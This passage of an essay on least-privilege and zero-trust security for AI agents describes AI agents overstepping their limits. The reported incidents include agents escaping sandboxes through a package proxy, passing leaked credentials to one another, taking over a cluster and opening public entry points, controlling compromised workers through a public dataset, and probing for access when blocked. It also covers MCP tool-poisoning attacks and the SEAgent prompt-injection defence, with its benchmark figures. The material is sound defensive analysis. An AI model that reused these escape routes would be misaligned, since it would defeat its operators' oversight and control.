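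The paper leaves open the hardest question, which is how to set least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". It also leaves open what to do when a user is allowed to see several pieces of data separately but perhaps not the combined answer an agent makes from them. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's eventual practice guide may settle some of these questions, but its first version will leave out agents from untrusted outside sources.

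The US National Security Agency notes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) that MCP makes authorisation optional and doesn't define how to tie a session to an identity. Many tool servers omit authentication, and those that include it often don't distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete. The core specification also doesn't require tokens to expire.

Even a user's approval can become outdated, because an approved server can often change what it does without asking again. In one demonstration, a malicious server described a harmless tool when the user installed it, then switched to a harmful description after the second use and got the user's WhatsApp messages. The NSA also describes a GitHub tool server whose genuine credential covered all of a user's repositories, which let a compromised tool copy private content into a public one. The agency suggests adding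 the missing checks around MCP, for instance with a proxy or firewall in front of the server, which seems sensible because many servers are no longer maintained.

### Working out what an agent can reach

An administrator who wants to apply least privilege needs to know what an agent can reach now. Saltzer and Schroeder posed an early form of this problem when they asked whether a user called O'Hara could access file X in any way. Checking O'Hara's current permissions isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change who has access to the file, or change who may change that access, and so on.

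The same reasoning works for internal endpoints. Start with the agent's permissions, add every endpoint that accepts them, add whatever those endpoints grant, and repeat until nothing new appears. For each endpoint e, let need(e) be the permissions a caller must have and give(e) be what the endpoint supplies in return. If P₀ is the agent's starting set, then:

Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∪ ⋃ { give(e) : need(e) ⊆ Pₖ }

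The calculation ends when Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ, which always happens eventually because the set only grows and the number of permissions is finite. Being on the private network counts as a permission here because many endpoints accept it as one.

Suppose the agent repairing the leap-year fault works in a small invented company with six internal services. Its machine has no direct internet access.

| Service | What a caller needs | What the caller gets |
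|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | A place on the network | Any file on the public internet |
| Metadata service | A place on the machine | The machine's role credential |
| Test database | A place on the network | Made-up invoices |
| Log server | A place on the network, or a password | Logs, one of which contains the secret store's password |
| Invoice store | The role credential | Real invoices |
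| Secret store | Its password | Passwords for production systems |

The log server's password is for staff working from home. A contractor once published it in a public code repository by accident, and it still works.

With trust by location, the agent reaches four services in the first round: the proxy, the metadata service, the test database and the log server. These supply the role credential and the secret store's password, so in the second round the agent reaches the two services that check credentials, the invoice store and the secret store. The third round adds no services, so the agent can reach six in total.

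Now the administrator makes every service check its callers and gives the agent a credential that expires when the repair is finished. The credential lets the agent download from the proxy and read the test database. The metadata service can't limit access by task, so the administrator turns it off on the agent's machine. In the first round, the agent reaches only the proxy and the test database. But the proxy still fetches any public file, including the one with the contractor's password, which opens the log server in the second round. The logs open the secret store in the third, so the agent can still reach four services in total.

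Finally, the administrator loads the proxy with approved packages and disconnects it from the internet. The agent can no longer get the contractor's password, which leaves only the proxy and the test database, both needed for the repair. Egress controls, which people usually think of as a way to keep data in, also keep credentials out here. OpenAI's agents did find usable credentials on the public internet.

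So far the calculation has assumed that every service works as designed. To allow for an unknown flaw, the administrator can repeat the calculation, assuming that the agent fully controls one of the services it can reach. Suppose that service is the proxy, and the company gives all its machines the same role. The proxy's machine still has a metadata service, so the agent can get the role's credential there and use it to access the invoice store.

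| Arrangement | Services within reach | Public internet |
|---|---|---|
| Trust by location | 6 | Yes |
| Narrow credential for the task | 4 | Yes |
| Narrow credential, no egress | 2 | No |
| The same, but the agent controls the proxy | 4 | No |

Giving the proxy a separate role with no access to invoices would reduce the last figure to three. The counts are a poor measure of harm, because losing the secret store is far worse than losing the test database. The method also depends on a complete table. An administrator would leave out a forgotten password in a log, and an agent with enough time may find it first.

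### What each control leaves open

Per-task credentials stop an agent from using services its job doesn't require, but the agent can pass them on. In July, according to OpenAI, one agent posted a Hugging Face production credential to the message board and agents in other runs used it. A credential is safer if it works only for the program that received it, much as AWS's metadata session tokens work only on one machine. The administrator also has to look for functions that need no credential, like the folder creation that OpenAI's agents used for messages.

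An allowlist permits traffic only to approved destinations, but it doesn't restrict what an agent uses them for. At Hugging Face, the agents controlled compromised workers through a public dataset on the company's own platform. The workers collected commands there and uploaded the results, so the traffic went to a site they would be expected to contact. Any approved site where strangers can store files can be used the same way, and one that fetches pages for its users lets an agent reach many destinations that aren't on the list.

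Virtual-machine sandboxes protect the host better than containers do, but they don't restrict what the agent can contact. That requires network limits enforced from outside the sandbox. OpenAI's limits still blocked a direct connection after an agent had taken over its virtual machine, but they let the agent out through the package proxy.

Such limits also need to be outside the workload's control. After agents took over OpenAI's cluster, they set up public entry points using load balancers, which direct internet traffic to internal machines. A firewall is little use if whoever takes over the cluster can also reconfigure the network around it. The firewall needs to be managed from a separate administrator account whose credentials aren't stored on the cluster.

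Isolating the supporting services would have been the most effective defence against the message board. If each run had its own package proxy, agents in different runs would have had no shared place to leave notes. But a private proxy with a flaw and an internet connection still gives the one agent that uses it a way out. Separate proxies also cost more, and someone has to patch every copy.

### What OpenAI changed

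OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, and at first denied all outbound traffic. It also deleted private links between that environment and its web cache, and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers.

OpenAI's longer-term design bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. Two separate layers enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster around it. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. It says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. The design is meant to leave few ways out even if an attacker takes over a whole machine or cluster.

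This addresses most of what went wrong in July, but some of the work was still in progress when OpenAI described it in August. There is also an exception: high-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies cached internet content, and other workloads may get permission to fetch live pages through it. Agents misused OpenAI's earlier web cache in May. The new service may be much more restricted, but it is also a shared component connected to the outside.

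OpenAI has also extended the monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action, and expects them to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is easier to say with hindsight, and staff let a run continue after an alert in June, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the better monitor.

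### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted on August 31 that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When a partner left internet access open, the instructions contained no explicit limits, nothing checked that the sandbox was sealed, and no monitor could step in.

Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or leave a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger sandboxes and searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found no escapes from its own sandbox tooling, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used without compromising anything outside.

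Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to several practices. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the partner keeps the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. The partner confirms this setup before every evaluation and, under close supervision, has the model try to escape from it. The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claiming it has no access, as earlier instructions did. This change is easy to make and would probably have helped.

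Some of Anthropic's improvements predate July. Since April, a company-wide security effort had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired some shared services. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic writes that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had applied something close to zero trust to its own infrastructure, but those protections did not apply when it ran its models in someone else's environment.

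### SEAgent and the path behind a request

Checking requests one at a time can miss a harmful combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read messages and to unlock a door, and a stranger's message could then lead it to unlock the door. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, a framework that checks how information reached a tool call before the tool runs. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system enforces fixed rules that the programs under it can't override.

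Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation broadly. If T(q) is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a user's request q, an action τ is an escalation when:

τ ∉ T(q)

An agent can use a permission it legitimately has to do something the user didn't ask for, and ordinary access control would allow it. Nobody can list in advance what every request will require, so SEAgent instead uses rules about the path information takes.

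It draws a graph of each round of work, with users, agents, tools and databases as points and the information passing between them as arrows. Tools carry five labels:

- what they act on (something local, external or physical);
- whether they read, write or execute;
- how sensitive the operation is;
- whether their output is trusted;
- whether it is personal.

Agents and databases have simpler labels. Each rule specifies a path through the graph, the labels that trigger the rule, and whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

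In one example, a user installs a web-browsing agent from an unverified source. The agent has hidden instructions to ask a trusted agent to unlock the front door before each search. This is another confused deputy problem, because the browsing agent can't use the lock itself. Even though a trusted agent makes the final call, SEAgent blocks it because the path starts at an unverified agent and ends at a sensitive tool.

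The researchers tested four rules. One stops untrusted external content from leading to a sensitive write or execute action. Another keeps sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool, and the remaining two cover unverified databases and unverified agents. The table compares SEAgent with an unprotected agent and IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from each other. Its ranges span different kinds of harm and, for IsolateGPT, different places where the poisoned text was inserted.

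| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through tool results, InjecAgent | 7.2–46.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through a poisoned database, InjecAgent | 49.7–80.0% | 3.3–54.6% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
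| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |

The security results are impressive, but they depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. The researchers measured usefulness on a separate benchmark, API-Bank, which contains no attacks. They had no large benchmark for unverified agents and confused deputies and relied on a case study.

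SEAgent raised only two false alarms on API-Bank. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, which is poor advice because almost anyone can edit the site. It seems to me that the rule worked as intended in both cases, although it was unhelpful for those tasks.

Checking the rules takes only 3 to 6 milliseconds. The framework's memory component, which carries selected information from one round to the next, adds much more time. With it switched on, one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds on average, up from 1.8, and used about 35% more tokens. Overall correctness fell from 73% to 68%, a drop the researchers call modest, but on two-tool tasks it fell from 74% to 50%. In longer jobs shared between several agents, the component cut token use by 32% and 39% in two scenarios,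 and the agents met more of their goals, though in some cases only slightly. The researchers left labelling and rule enforcement out of those runs, so the results measure only the memory component's effect.

SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas a fail-safe default would deny it. Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. A misaligned model that starts from a trusted user's request and uses only trusted tools may never trigger a rule.

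SEAgent would suit a coding agent poorly. In the leap-year repair, the agent reads a library's documentation from the web and then edits the billing program. If the documentation counts as untrusted and the edit as moderately sensitive, SEAgent blocks the repair. The developer could have SEAgent ask for approval instead, but one option it offers is to always allow the same pattern, and a busy developer will probably choose it.

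### Valid credentials, faulty checks and impossible tasks

Stricter checking can't prevent every misuse of a valid credential. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with the login and computer of a human resources employee may still be able to read the employee database. They also warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf. Zero trust still limits the damage, because the stolen account can't open anything else. It can also flag unusual behaviour, though this works better for an employee with regular habits than for an agent whose work changes with every task.

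For the most damaging actions, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege is more useful. It requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that deceiving one holder isn't enough to authorize the action. For example, an agent might prepare a payment that only a person can release. This wouldn't suit every file edit, but few jobs involve many highly damaging actions.

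The checking service can also have flaws, as Artifactory did when it accepted agents' forged permissions. A policy engine that must approve each connection is an even better target, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised one could approve access it should refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line. A program that only checks tokens is more likely to meet that standard than one that also stores packages in dozens of formats.

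OpenAI concludes that defenders should never assume any single control is fully robust and should use several independent ones. Independence is important, because two services that accept tokens signed with the same key will both fail if someone steals the key. Even independent layers have limits against large numbers of agents. Suppose three layers each stop nine attempts in ten, so that one attempt in a thousand gets past all of them. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number on OpenAI's message board, each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

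1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

These rates are invented, and real attempts wouldn't be independent, since the agents shared what they learned. But the calculation shows why prevention also needs detection, so that someone notices the first hundred failures and stops the run.

Tight limits may provoke the behaviour they guard against, and I find this objection the hardest to dismiss. Rose and colleagues note that a company could cut a resource off from the network and allow access only from a connected terminal, but that this would usually stop people from doing their work. Where people would complain or give up, a persistent model may look for another way in, as OpenAI's agent did in May when it couldn't open the documents for its spreadsheet.

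Changing the task makes more sense than loosening the limits, which would have given that agent the internet access OpenAI meant to deny it. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it, and a company could similarly test whether an ordinary job still works under a new restriction. If a job is still blocked, the agent needs a permitted way to stop or ask for access, and a scaffold that doesn't treat stopping as failure. These measures don't strengthen the restriction, but fewer agents should probe it as a result.
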